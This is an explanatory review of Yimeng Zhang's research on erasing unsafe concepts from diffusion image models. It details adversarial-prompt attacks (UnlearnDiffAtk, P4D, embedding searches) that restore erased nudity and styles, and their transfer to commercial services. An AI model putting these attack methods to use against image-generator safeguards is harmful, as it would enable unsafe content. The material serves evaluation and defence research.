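# Yimeng Zhang's work on whether image models can be made to forget unsafe concepts

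## Yimeng Zhang and the first methods for erasing concepts, to 2023

Concept erasure means changing a trained image model to stop it producing a chosen kind of content, style or object. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) found in *To Generate or Not* that models changed in this way to "forget" unsafe content could still produce it after a computer search slightly altered the prompt.

Yimeng Zhang, joint first author of that paper with Jinghan Jia, studied electrical engineering at Sheffield (bachelor's degree, 2018) and Columbia (master's, 2020), then completed a doctorate in computer science at Michigan State University in 2025 under Sijia Liu in the OPTML (Optimization and Trustworthy Machine Learning) Group. Before turning to image generators, Zhang worked on defending classifiers. In *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022) studied how to protect an image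 classifier against tiny, deliberate changes to its input when the owner will not reveal how it works inside. They put a noise-removing network in front of the classifier and trained it using only the classifier's answers to queries. On a standard set of small photographs, the share that the classifier was guaranteed to label correctly under any change below a set size rose from 19.16% with a simpler version of the method to 54.87%. Zhang's homepage lists efficiency in training, models and datasets as the first research interest and describes safety as a key part of the same work. Zhang is now an applied scientist at Amazon, and the latest first-author papers are on other subjects. *Shop-R1* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, trains language models to imitate people shopping online.

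### How a diffusion model turns a prompt into a picture

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text prompt. In Stable Diffusion, the openly released model used in the early erasure research, a text encoder looks up a token embedding (a list of numbers) for each word or word piece and combines these into a representation of the whole prompt. A second network, the denoiser, uses this representation and the current noisy picture to predict which part of the picture is noise. The program subtracts a little of the predicted noise and runs the denoiser again. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) explain in *Safe Latent Diffusion* that the model works in small steps because predicting all the noise at once is extremely hard. The denoiser is a type of network called a U-Net, and the prompt enters it through cross-attention layers, which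 match regions of the picture to words.

Developers train the denoiser on captioned pictures. They mix a known amount of random noise into a picture, feed the result and the caption to the network, and score its prediction against the noise they put in. The score, or training loss, is the mean squared error between the two:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

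Here ε is the true noise, ε with the subscript θ is the noise predicted by a denoiser with weights θ, z is the compressed picture at noise level t, and c is the encoded caption. E is the average over many pictures, captions and noise levels. If the true noise at one point is 0.5 and the denoiser predicts 0.8, the squared error there is 0.09. Training adjusts the weights to reduce such errors.

This loss treats every caption alike. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on more than two billion captioned pictures from the web, without removing those that the dataset's makers had labelled as possibly inappropriate. So the model learned to draw whatever the pictures contained, including pornography and living artists' styles.

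Developers also drop captions at random during training, so the denoiser learns to predict noise both with a prompt (the conditional prediction) and without one (the unconditional prediction). When generating an image, the program makes both predictions and enlarges the difference between them. For example, if one of the thousands of numbers in a prediction is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.8 with it, a guidance scale of 7.5 gives 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 4.7. Researchers call this classifier-free guidance, and the best-known early erasure method amounts to reversing it.

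### Why filters and retraining fell short

The first version of Stable Diffusion came with a safety checker, a classifier that inspects each finished image and withholds the ones it flags. The code and weights were public, so anyone running the model could delete the checker. On a public image site, Schramowski and colleagues tried prompts that they knew the checker would block, and got the images, apparently without any restriction. Filtering prompts does not help much either, because a prompt filter also sits outside the model, and they found that harmless-looking prompts can yield unsafe pictures.

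The other option was to clean the training data and start again. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, put the computing bill for doing this with Stable Diffusion 2.0 at 150,000 GPU-hours. What it bought was modest. They ran both versions on I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that Schramowski and colleagues had collected from real users, and counted the images in which an automatic detector found exposed body parts. Version 1.4 produced 796 of them and the retrained version 2.0 still produced 417. (Users also reported that the cleaning may have hurt picture quality.)

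Retraining is even less practical when removal requests arrive one at a time, because the model would have to be trained from scratch after each one. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, began from the view that every creator should have the right to opt out of a model at any time, for any image.

Erasure seemed to avoid both problems. A developer would adjust the finished model's weights and release the result, so there would be no separate filter for a user to delete.

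Successful erasure depends on what the developer wants to remove. Nudity has to disappear from every picture, including those whose prompts never mention it. A painter's style should disappear when a prompt names the painter, while other painters' styles should remain. Erasing an object such as a church means removing the whole class, in all its forms, without changing how other objects look. Zhang and colleagues later tested these cases separately, as concept, style and object unlearning ("unlearning" is the other common word for erasure).

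### Erased Stable Diffusion, step by step

Gandikota and colleagues named their method Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD. It retrains the denoiser and needs no pictures, only the name of the concept, because the original model supplies everything else. They started from a wish about probabilities:

$$P_{\theta}(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The original model has weights θ* and the new one θ. The new model should produce a picture x less often the more strongly the original model connects x with the concept c, and η sets how harsh the penalty is. By Bayes' rule, the term in the denominator depends on how likely x is given the prompt c, compared with how likely it is with no prompt at all. Logarithms turn that ratio into a difference. A result called Tweedie's formula then allows noise predictions to stand in for the slopes of the log-probabilities, and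 out comes a target that a denoiser can train on:

$$\text{target} = u - \eta\,(k - u)$$

Here u is the original model's unconditional prediction for a noisy picture, and k is its prediction for the same picture given the concept's name. The target is u minus η times the difference between k and u.

The procedure uses two copies of the denoiser, one frozen and one trainable. The trainable copy partly denoises an image with the concept's name as the prompt. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in this image twice, once with the name and once without. The formula combines these two predictions into a target, and the program adjusts the trainable copy so that its own prediction, given the name, moves toward that target. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 such updates.

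With the earlier numbers (unconditional 0.2, conditional 0.8, η = 1), the difference is 0.6, so the target is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. The concept's name raised the prediction by 0.6 in the original model and should lower it by the same amount in the erased model. Guidance then magnifies this reversal. If the unconditional prediction stays at 0.2, a guidance scale of 7.5 gives 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.6) = −4.3, compared with 4.7 in the original model. Raising η to 3 moves the training target to −1.6.

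What gets erased depends a good deal on which weights are retrained. A variant called ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the model, so the erasure stays tied to the prompt's words. This suits erasing a painter's style. ESD-u changes the other layers, which help form the picture whether or not the prompt mentions the concept. When Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to erase Van Gogh's style, other artists' styles also lost some of their features. Developers want this broader effect when they erase nudity.

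On the I2P prompts, ESD-u with η = 1 cut the number of images with exposed body parts by 83%, from 796 to 134, far fewer than remained after retraining on filtered data. The reduction rose to 88% with η = 3 and 92% with η = 10. However, a separate classifier's accuracy on pictures of unrelated objects fell by 7% with η = 1, 14% with η = 3 and 34% with η = 10.

The evidence on styles comes from a small study in which thirteen people rated, from 1 to 5, how likely an image was to be by the same artist as five real works. Stable Diffusion's imitations averaged 3.21, not far below the 3.85 for the artist's genuine works. ESD-x lowered the imitations' average to 1.12.

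Objects were harder to erase. Across ten classes, the share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased object fell on average from 78.2% to 12.6%, while recognition of the other nine fell from 78.2% to 63.2%. For churches, recognition fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%. After erasure, the model tended to leave out the crosses but keep the building, so at least in this case the method had removed a distinctive feature and left most of the concept intact.

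### The other early methods

Several groups arrived at the same problem within months of one another.

- Safe Latent Diffusion, the oldest of these methods, leaves the weights alone and steers each denoising step away from a written list of unsafe concepts at generation time, so a user with the code can leave the steering out.
- Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forget-Me-Not* (the first author is Eric Zhang, not Yimeng), retrain the denoiser to shrink the attention it gives to a concept's name, in as little as 30 seconds.
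- Concept ablation, the method of Kumari and colleagues, overwrites the target with a broader "anchor" concept, so that a request for Grumpy Cat yields some ordinary cat, and takes about five minutes per concept.
- Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, skip training and solve one equation for new cross-attention weights, which takes under a minute.

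The last method made it practical to erase many concepts at once, but only within limits. The untouched model had an FID of 14.49 (FID measures how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, and lower is better). This rose to 15.09 with 100 artists erased and to 72.40 with 500.

Newer methods have superseded these, but researchers still use them as baselines. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a successor that makes more than 1,000 edits to one model. ESD dates from the time of Stable Diffusion v1.4, and *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) reports that ESD is incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, which generates images by a different sampling scheme. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026), for instance, still compares against ESD.

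### What the early tests took for granted

Gandikota and colleagues wrote that ESD "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights" because it removes the concept from the weights. Their experiments do not establish this, because nobody wrote the test prompts with the erased model in mind. The I2P prompts came from people using ordinary image generators, the style prompts named the artist, and the object test used a single plain sentence containing the class name. The results are good evidence that people who ask in ordinary ways will get much less of the erased content, but little evidence about people who deliberately try to get around the erasure.

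The training target has the same gap. It specifies what the denoiser should predict when the input is the concept's name, but not when other inputs might lead to the same picture. A developer has to hope that the change carries over to those inputs. With ESD-u it evidently does to some extent, since the I2P count fell so much.

Others were more careful at the time. Kumari and colleagues showed that after they ablated Van Gogh from a model, it would still paint *The Starry Night* if the prompt gave the painting's title. They noted that the title could be ablated too, but only after someone had discovered the problem. They also said they could not rule out that someone might find a working prompt by optimisation. Eric Zhang and colleagues similarly rejected the crude remedy of deleting a word from the model's vocabulary, because a search for a substitute embedding can bring the concept back.

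The worry was in print by March 2023, and a few researchers were already building attacks on image models. But the field lacked a systematic test of erased models against prompts optimised to defeat them, and Zhang, Jia and colleagues set out to supply one with UnlearnDiffAtk. Until then, most of the reported success rested on the assumption that if a model no longer draws something in response to a plain request, it has lost the ability to draw it.

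## The 2023 test that brought erased concepts back

Early tests of erased models measured roughly average behaviour, but Zhang and colleagues tested the worst case. Researchers had long tested image classifiers this way, using the kind of tiny, deliberate changes that Zhang's earlier work defended against. The 2023 test changes the text prompt instead. It keeps the original prompt and searches for three to five extra tokens (words or word pieces) that make the erased model draw what it was supposed to have forgotten.

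The test, UnlearnDiffAtk (for "unlearned diffusion attack"), is white-box, meaning the tester can read the model's weights and compute with them. A program can then calculate, rather than guess, which small changes to the added tokens would bring the output closer to the erased content.

### A classifier inside the image generator

The search needs a score for each candidate prompt. A tester could generate a picture from the prompt and run an image classifier on it, but this requires a good classifier for the erased concept. Zhang and colleagues instead took the score from the erased model itself, using the finding by Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, that a diffusion model can classify images.

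Li and colleagues turned image generators into classifiers with no further training. To tell whether a photograph shows a Great Pyrenees or a Samoyed, for example, they add random noise to it and run the denoiser once with each breed as the prompt. The prompt that describes the picture better should give the more accurate prediction of the noise. They repeat this with many samples of noise and pick the prompt with the lowest average error. One diffusion model reached 79.1% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes.

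The justification starts from Bayes' rule. For a picture x and a list of candidate prompts, the probability that prompt number i is the right label is

$$p(c_i \mid x) = \frac{p(c_i)\,p(x \mid c_i)}{\sum_j p(c_j)\,p(x \mid c_j)}$$

If every prompt is equally likely beforehand (a uniform prior), the terms p(c) cancel. That leaves the likelihoods p(x | c), which nobody can compute exactly for a diffusion model. However, training such a model amounts to raising a lower bound on the logarithm of this likelihood, and the bound is roughly a constant minus the average denoising error. Li and colleagues therefore used the error as a stand-in. Writing D(c) for the average squared error on the picture given prompt c, the rule becomes

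$$p(c_i \mid x) \approx \frac{e^{-D(c_i)}}{\sum_j e^{-D(c_j)}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j e^{D(c_i)-D(c_j)}}$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between errors. If two prompts have errors of 1 and 3, the prompt with the lower error gets a probability of about 88%, the same as if the errors were 101 and 103.

### From classifying a picture to searching for a prompt

UnlearnDiffAtk uses this classifier in reverse. It fixes a "target image" that shows the erased concept and searches for the prompt c′ to which the erased model would assign the highest probability as the image's label. By the last formula, this means minimizing the sum of the terms exp(D(c′) − D(c_j)).

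Two difficulties remain. The sum requires a separate error estimate for every prompt on the list, which is slow: Li and colleagues needed about 1,000 seconds to classify one ImageNet picture with Stable Diffusion. It is also unclear which other prompts belong on the list. Zhang and colleagues dealt with both by using Jensen's inequality, a standard result about convex functions, to bound each term:

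$$e^{D(c') - D(c_j)} \le \tfrac{1}{2}e^{2D(c')} + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-2D(c_j)}$$

The second part does not depend on c′, so the search can ignore it. The first part shrinks whenever D(c′) shrinks. All that is left to minimise is the erased model's own denoising error on the target image:

$$\min_{c'} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_{\text{tgt},t}, c', t) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here θ is the erased model's weights, ε is the noise the tester added, and x with the subscript "tgt, t" is the target image at noise level t. Minimising a bound can give a different answer from minimising the original quantity, but the paper proves that the two agree when there are only two labels. They also agree whichever other prompts are on the list, as long as the list is fixed, because each of those prompts' terms equals exp(D(c′)) multiplied by a number that doesn't depend on c′.

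The final formula is the ordinary training loss of a diffusion model, but in UnlearnDiffAtk the tester adjusts the caption and keeps the weights fixed, instead of adjusting the weights for a fixed caption. ESD had trained the denoiser to make wrong predictions when it receives the concept's name, so the tester searches for other words with which its predictions are still right. If adding certain words to the caption helps the denoiser clean up a noisy picture of a church, the same words will probably steer it towards a church when it starts from pure noise. Because this isn't certain, the test still generates a picture at the end and has a classifier judge it.

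A prompt consists of discrete tokens, so the program cannot gradually change one word into another. It adjusts the embeddings of the added tokens by small amounts and then maps them back to real entries in the model's vocabulary. The resulting text may look like nonsense, but a user could type it.

### Two other ways to search

Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting4Debugging*, developed a similar test at the same time, known as P4D. The original, unerased model first draws an unsafe picture from an unsafe prompt. The search then looks for a prompt that makes the erased model predict the same noise as the original model does:

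$$\min_{c'} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c', t) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

The original model's weights are θ*, and c is the unsafe prompt. P4D has to run two denoisers because it compares the erased model's prediction with the original model's. UnlearnDiffAtk needs only one because it compares the erased model's prediction with the true noise, which the tester already has.

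The tester still needs a target image. In the main experiments, these images came from Stable Diffusion v1.4, the original model from which developers had erased concepts, but images from other sources also worked. When Zhang and colleagues used images from Stable Diffusion v2.1 instead, the success rate against ESD fell only from 76.05% to 73.94% for nudity and stayed at 60% for churches. They also recovered erased content using pictures from the internet.

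Embedding attacks don't require the prompt to consist of words. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) gave the model a made-up word and searched for a token embedding that would make it stand for the erased concept. They did this by minimising the same denoising error over a small set of example pictures. Because the numbers in an embedding can take any values, the search can consider far more possibilities than one confined to a fixed vocabulary, and it doesn't have to convert the result back into words.

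The attack worked on all seven erasure methods tested. Across ten kinds of object, a classifier recognised the erased object in an average of 9.89% of pictures before the attack and 57.94% after. For churches erased with ESD, recognition rose from 0.8% to 87.4%.

To check whether a freely chosen embedding might teach the model something new, Pham and colleagues trained two small models on handwritten digits, one of which never saw one of the digits. The technique worked much worse on the missing digit. This supports their view that the erased models still contained the concepts and had merely stopped responding to the usual words, which they called a form of "input filtering". Using such an embedding requires feeding numbers directly into the text encoder. UnlearnDiffAtk instead uses adversarial prompts made of ordinary tokens, so it is a stricter test of whether someone who can only type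 could exploit the weakness.

### What the test covered

Zhang and colleagues tested five methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4: ESD, Forget-Me-Not, concept ablation, Unified Concept Editing and the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion. They tested each method only on tasks it was designed for, and left Unified Concept Editing out of the nudity test because they could not reproduce its published results.

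The unsafe prompts came from the I2P set, with 142 for nudity, 756 for violence and 727 for illegal activity. There were 50 prompts for Van Gogh's style and 50 for each of four objects. GPT-4 wrote the object prompts, and the team checked that the unaltered model drew the objects from them.

The team used automatic classifiers to judge whether an attack had succeeded. One detected nudity, another detected violence and illegal activity, a third sorted paintings into 129 styles, and a fourth recognised objects. For paintings, the team reported two success rates. The top-1 rate counted an attack as successful only if Van Gogh was the classifier's first guess, while the top-3 rate counted it if Van Gogh was among the first three.

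### Results

The attack success rate is the share of test prompts for which the classifier finds the erased content. These are the main results, with the rate for the unaltered prompts in the "no attack" column:

| Erased content | Erasure method | No attack | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | ESD | 20.42% | 69.71% | 76.05% |
| Nudity | Forget-Me-Not | 88.03% | 97.89% | 97.89% |
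| Nudity | Safe Latent Diffusion | 33.10% | 77.46% | 82.39% |
| Van Gogh, top-1 | ESD | 2% | 30% | 32% |
| Church | ESD | 14% | 56% | 60% |
| Garbage truck | ESD | 2% | 20% | 24% |

Forget-Me-Not had barely erased nudity. Unified Concept Editing did little better with Van Gogh, since 62% of its pictures passed for his work without any attack. Adversarial prompts therefore had little left to restore in these models.

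ESD did suppress the concepts under ordinary prompts, and it resisted better than the others on nudity, style and objects. Garbage trucks mostly stayed erased. On violence, though, its rate rose from 27.12% to 80.82%, while Safe Latent Diffusion's reached only 62.57%. Safe Latent Diffusion's protection has a drawback, since Pham and colleagues noted that its strongest setting can completely change what a picture shows. The Van Gogh result depends a good deal on the scoring. If any of the classifier's first three guesses counts, ESD's rate rises from 16% to 76%.

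The difference between UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D is small. P4D did slightly better in several comparisons, including illegal activity with ESD (85.83% against 85.01%). UnlearnDiffAtk has a clearer advantage in computing time, averaging 26.29 minutes per prompt on the I2P tasks on one professional graphics card, compared with 34.70 for P4D.

### How many blocked prompts the attack reopened

The success rate under attack includes prompts that produced the erased concept even without an attack. When ESD was used to erase nudity, 29 of the 142 prompts still produced it without an attack, and 108 did under attack. The attack therefore worked on 79 of the 113 prompts that ESD had blocked, or 70%.

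Counting this way changes the comparison between methods. The attack succeeded on 14 of the 17 prompts that Forget-Me-Not had blocked (82%) and 70 of the 95 that Safe Latent Diffusion had blocked (74%). Forget-Me-Not's rate rose by only about ten percentage points because it had blocked so few prompts, not because it was robust.

When Chin and colleagues reported their results for P4D, they left out the prompts that ESD had failed to block even without P4D. On 361 nudity prompts that ESD had blocked, the two versions of P4D succeeded with 50.65% and 47.19%, and at least one of them succeeded with 66.58%. The 69.71% in the table is not directly comparable because it includes the prompts they left out.

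As a control, Zhang and colleagues also tried adding random text to the nudity prompts, with as many tries per prompt as the search had steps. Random text succeeded against ESD on 82 of 142 prompts (57.75%). If that count again includes the 29 unaided failures, random text reopened 53 of the blocked prompts and the full search reopened 79. Repeated random tries were therefore enough to expose much of the weakness. A classifier that makes occasional mistakes will produce more false successes the more pictures it checks, but random text had the same number of chances, so this is unlikely to explain the search's lead.

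Chin and colleagues found a much weaker effect. When they inserted random tokens into prompts that ESD had blocked, nudity returned in only 14.13% of cases. Their baseline did not search repeatedly, and the difference in the number of attempts probably explains much of the gap.

Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, that erased concepts can also return when the prompt stays the same and only the random noise from which each picture starts changes. They took prompts that had looked safe with the benchmark's fixed starting noise and tried each with 20 others. Nudity returned in 7% of the new pictures from ESD, 25% from Unified Concept Editing and 55% from Forget-Me-Not, so a prompt that passes once may have done so by chance.

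### Does a white-box attack matter?

An obvious objection is that the attacker needs the model's weights and nearly half an hour of computing per prompt. Someone with those resources could often download the original Stable Diffusion and ask for the picture directly, or retrain the erased model on a few examples, as Pham and colleagues pointed out. *JailbreakDiffBench* (2025), a benchmark for attacks on image generators, argues for testing in realistic settings and describes direct attacks on models as "nearly impossible" in practice.

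Zhang and colleagues present their test as a worst-case evaluation, modelled on those for image classifiers. It shows whether the safeguard holds against a strong attacker, and a developer who has the weights can run it before release. The white-box setting also suits the claim being tested, since ESD's creators had said the erasure would hold even against users with the weights.

An attacker may also have the erased model but not the original, for instance if a company releases only the erased version. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) lists several ways weights could get out, including deliberate open release, online breaches and insiders.

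Some attacks don't require the model's weights. Random text doesn't, and it accounted for about two thirds of the prompts that UnlearnDiffAtk reopened. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) distinguishes white-box attacks from a family of black-box attacks that search for prompts using only the model's outputs. Prompts found on one model can also work on others, so someone with access to the weights can supply prompts to people without it. Chin and colleagues found that about 95% of the prompts that P4D had discovered against ESD also worked on Safe Latent Diffusion's strongest setting. When they took prompts that had beaten all four of their safeguarded models and tried them on commercial services, 30.70% worked on Midjourney and 8.77% on DALL·E 3.

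The objection does limit what the 76% rate means. Few users will run an optimiser, so the rate doesn't predict how often they will get nudity out of ESD. But it does show that ESD had not removed the concept from the weights.

### "... For Now"

The paper's full title ends with the claim that models with erased concepts can still easily be made to generate unsafe images "... For Now". Zhang and colleagues called for stronger safeguards and offered UnlearnDiffAtk as a benchmark for them, leaving open the possibility that a later method might pass the test.

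*Semantic Surgery* (2025) reports a 0.0% success rate for UnlearnDiffAtk against its method, which checks the encoded prompt for the erased concept before generation begins, with a sharp cut-off between "present" and "absent". A successful attack proves that a working prompt exists, but a failed one may mean either that there is none or that the search could not find it. Chin and colleagues ran into this problem with Safe Latent Diffusion. One version of their P4D attack succeeded with 25.67% of prompts when the safeguard was active during the search. The rate rose to 40.98% when they switched the safeguard off for the search and back on for the final test, because the search could then find prompts it had missed.

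Researchers still use UnlearnDiffAtk as a standard white-box check, for example in *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026). Intel, where two of the UnlearnDiffAtk paper's authors worked, hosts a public leaderboard called *UnlearnDiffAtk-Benchmark*. It covers twelve erasure methods, eight of which were not in the original study, and developers can submit more. Besides attack success, it reports image quality (FID) and how well images match their prompts, because a model that could no longer draw anything would resist every attack.

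## Training erased models to resist adversarial prompts, 2024

The standard defence for image classifiers is adversarial training. At each step, a program alters pictures to fool the current classifier, which then learns the correct labels for the altered pictures. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to concept erasure in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. During erasure, their method, AdvUnlearn, searches for prompts that bring the concept back and trains the model against them.

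Zhang and colleagues describe this as the first systematic study of its kind. An earlier attempt, *Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023), used adversarial prompts to train small "erasers" that attach to the denoiser.

### Two nested problems

AdvUnlearn places one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem is an attack with the same objective as P4D: the program holds the model's weights fixed and searches for the prompt that makes the partly erased model behave most like the original. The outer problem is the defence, which changes the weights:

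$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{ESD}}(\theta, c_{\text{adv}}) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{r}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, r, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, r, t) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

As before, θ is the erased model's weights and θ* is the original's. The first term is ESD's training loss, with the adversarial prompt from the inner search (c with the subscript "adv") in place of the concept's name. The second term penalizes damage to ordinary pictures. The penalty grows as the erased model's predictions for a harmless prompt, r, differ more from the original's, and γ sets how much the penalty counts.

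Training alternates between the two problems 1,000 times. Each round starts a new search from a random point, puts the result in front of the concept's name and updates the weights once. The search restarts each round because an update that blocks one adversarial prompt may not block others. The search works on embeddings and never converts them back into words, so it covers more inputs than a user could type.

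### What FID and CLIP score measure

Besides attack success, the tests need a measure of picture quality. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares a large set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. An image-recognition network turns each picture into a list of numbers describing its features, and FID compares the averages and the spread of these numbers:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

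The μ terms are the average features of the real and generated sets, the Σ terms (covariance matrices) describe how the features vary, and Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal. With a single feature, the formula is the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the feature averages 5 with a standard deviation of 2 in the real pictures, and 4 with a standard deviation of 1 in the generated ones, the FID is (5 − 4)² + (2 − 1)² = 2.

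FID doesn't measure whether pictures match their prompts, so a model that produced realistic pictures of the wrong things could still do well. The CLIP score measures this match. CLIP is a pair of networks trained to match pictures with captions, and the score is the similarity between its encodings of a picture and the prompt, so higher is better. Zhang and colleagues computed both measures on 10,000 pictures, using captions from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. The unaltered Stable Diffusion v1.4 had an FID of 16.70 and a CLIP score of 0.311.

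### Erasing nudity, attempt by attempt

Zhang and colleagues arrived at the final method through a series of versions, and tested each with UnlearnDiffAtk:

| Part retrained | Adversarial prompts | Penalty for damage | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 100% | 16.70 |
| Denoiser (ordinary ESD) | No | No | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| Denoiser | Yes | No | 43.48% | 26.48 |
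| Denoiser | Yes | Yes | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| Text encoder | Yes | Yes | 21.13% | 19.34 |
| Text encoder (ESD alone) | No | No | 3.52% | 59.10 |

Zhang and colleagues first added the inner search to ESD and changed nothing else. Attack success fell by about 30 percentage points, but the images got visibly worse. The team suggests this happened because ESD's loss covers only what the model should avoid, so nothing protects its other outputs during adversarial training.

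The penalty repaired most of the damage to image quality, but it also removed more than two thirds of the robustness gained from adversarial training. This left the model only slightly harder to attack than ordinary ESD. As long as they retrained the denoiser, they could not get both good pictures and substantial robustness.

Applying the same method to the text encoder improved both numbers. One reason for trying this was that the text encoder has far fewer weights than the denoiser and trains faster. Earlier research had also found that the parts of the model that control what appears in a picture are concentrated there. In addition, every typed prompt, however odd, passes through the text encoder. If the encoder turns many different wordings into something harmless, the unsafe request never reaches the denoiser.

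The last row is a control in which plain ESD was applied to the text encoder without adversarial prompts. It was much more robust than AdvUnlearn, but it ruined image quality. A text encoder is therefore easy to make robust if quality doesn't matter, so the penalty must contribute a lot to the final method's results. The experiments don't show how much, because they don't include a text encoder trained with the penalty but without adversarial prompts. There is some indirect evidence that the search for adversarial prompts helps. When Zhang and colleagues cut it from 30 steps to one, the attack success rate against AdvUnlearn rose from 21.13% to 28.87%.

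Two rival methods, ScissorHands and EraseDiff, limited UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate to 7.04% and 2.11%, but their image quality was poor, with FIDs of 128.53 and 233.31, and they produced much the same image whatever the prompt.

### Choosing what to preserve

The harmless prompts in the penalty all have the form "a photo of" followed by the name of an object class. Zhang and colleagues took the names from existing image collections and used a large language model to remove prompts that might conflict with the erasure. For an object such as a church, these were prompts that would produce the object or a synonym of it. Because a prompt can lead to nudity without mentioning it, they asked the language model which prompts were likely to lead to sensitive pictures. That left 243 prompts, and each round of training used five chosen at random.

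This choice had a surprisingly large effect on robustness. With object names from COCO, filtering the prompts cut the attack success rate from 38.03% to 21.13%. Presumably some of the unfiltered prompts trained the model to preserve images close to those it was supposed to forget. With names from ImageNet, the rate was 51.41% before filtering and 45.07% after, even though the sets were the same size. FID stayed between 18.85 and 19.34 throughout.

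### Styles, objects and the cost of training

AdvUnlearn did better on narrower concepts. For Van Gogh's style, the attack success rate was 2%, compared with 36% for ESD, and FID was 16.96, close to the original model's. For churches, the attack success rate was 6%, compared with 60% for ESD, and FID was 18.06. Among the other objects, the attack success rate ranged from 4% for tench (a fish) to 14% for parachutes. The erased models tended to drop the object and draw the rest of the prompt. For example, a request for a garbage truck in a parking lot produced a parking lot, and a request for a baby tench in a pond produced a baby in a pond.

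Retraining only the first layer of the text encoder was enough for styles and objects. For nudity, robustness kept improving as Zhang and colleagues retrained more layers, which suggests that nudity is harder to erase.

The inner search makes training slow. Each round took 78.57 seconds on one professional graphics card, or about 22 hours for 1,000 rounds. The one-step variant took 12.13 seconds per round, or less than three and a half hours in total. Its FID was 19.92, so for nudity the main drawback of the faster training was the extra eight points of attack success. In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) put AdvUnlearn's training time at about 15 hours, compared with 0.7 hours for ESD and five seconds for their own method, which also retrains only the text encoder.

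### Damage that FID misses

Judged by FID, AdvUnlearn's pictures remain almost as realistic, but they follow the prompt less closely. On the nudity task, the CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts, fell from 0.311 to 0.290, while ordinary ESD kept it at 0.302. Zhang and colleagues present AdvUnlearn as significantly better on both measures than SalUn, a method that retrains the weights most closely tied to a concept and that had a lower attack success rate (11.27%). The FIDs are far apart, at 19.34 for AdvUnlearn and 33.62 for SalUn, but SalUn's CLIP score was almost the same, at 0.287. AdvUnlearn's CLIP score fell less when the erased concept was Van Gogh's style (0.308) or churches (0.305).

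The experiments on γ also show the trade-off. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.7 increased the CLIP score from 0.282 to 0.300, but it also increased attack success from 13.18% to 36.63%. The published setting of 0.3 is a compromise between a higher CLIP score and fewer successful attacks. Training the text encoder instead of the denoiser made the trade-off much better, but greater robustness still meant a lower CLIP score.

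Later tests gave similar results. Farashah and colleagues found AdvUnlearn very robust, with three ready-made sets of adversarial prompts succeeding only 1.38% of the time on average, but its CLIP score was the second lowest of the eleven methods they compared. When they used it to erase one celebrity, a detector found a face in only 70.8% of the pictures that were supposed to show that person, so part of the apparent success came from not drawing a face at all. Their own method kept this figure above 96%. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, still call robust erasure without such losses "a central, unsolved problem". However, they list AdvUnlearn's attack success as 64.79%, the figure for the version that retrains the denoiser, so their comparison understates the final method's robustness.

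Neither FID nor the CLIP score identifies which abilities a model has lost. *UnlearnCanvas* (Yihua Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024), which Yimeng Zhang co-authored, introduced a benchmark that does. It consists of pictures of 20 kinds of object, each in 60 artistic styles, labelled by object and style. The team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on these pictures, erased one style or object at a time, and used a classifier to check what the model could still draw. After erasing a style, for example, they measured separately how often the model still drew the other styles and the objects correctly. They compared nine methods, not including AdvUnlearn. ESD and Unified Concept Editing each removed the target style from about 98% of pictures, but the classifier still recognised the objects in 93.96% of pictures after ESD and only 47.71% after Unified Concept Editing.

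### Attacks that do not use words

AdvUnlearn trains against P4D's objective, so Zhang and colleagues used UnlearnDiffAtk for the main tests to try an attack the model had not been trained on. But the two attacks are closely related, and their success rates against the nudity model were nearly the same (19.72% for P4D and 21.13% for UnlearnDiffAtk). Two other attacks, which search for ordinary text, had success rates of no more than 6% on any task.

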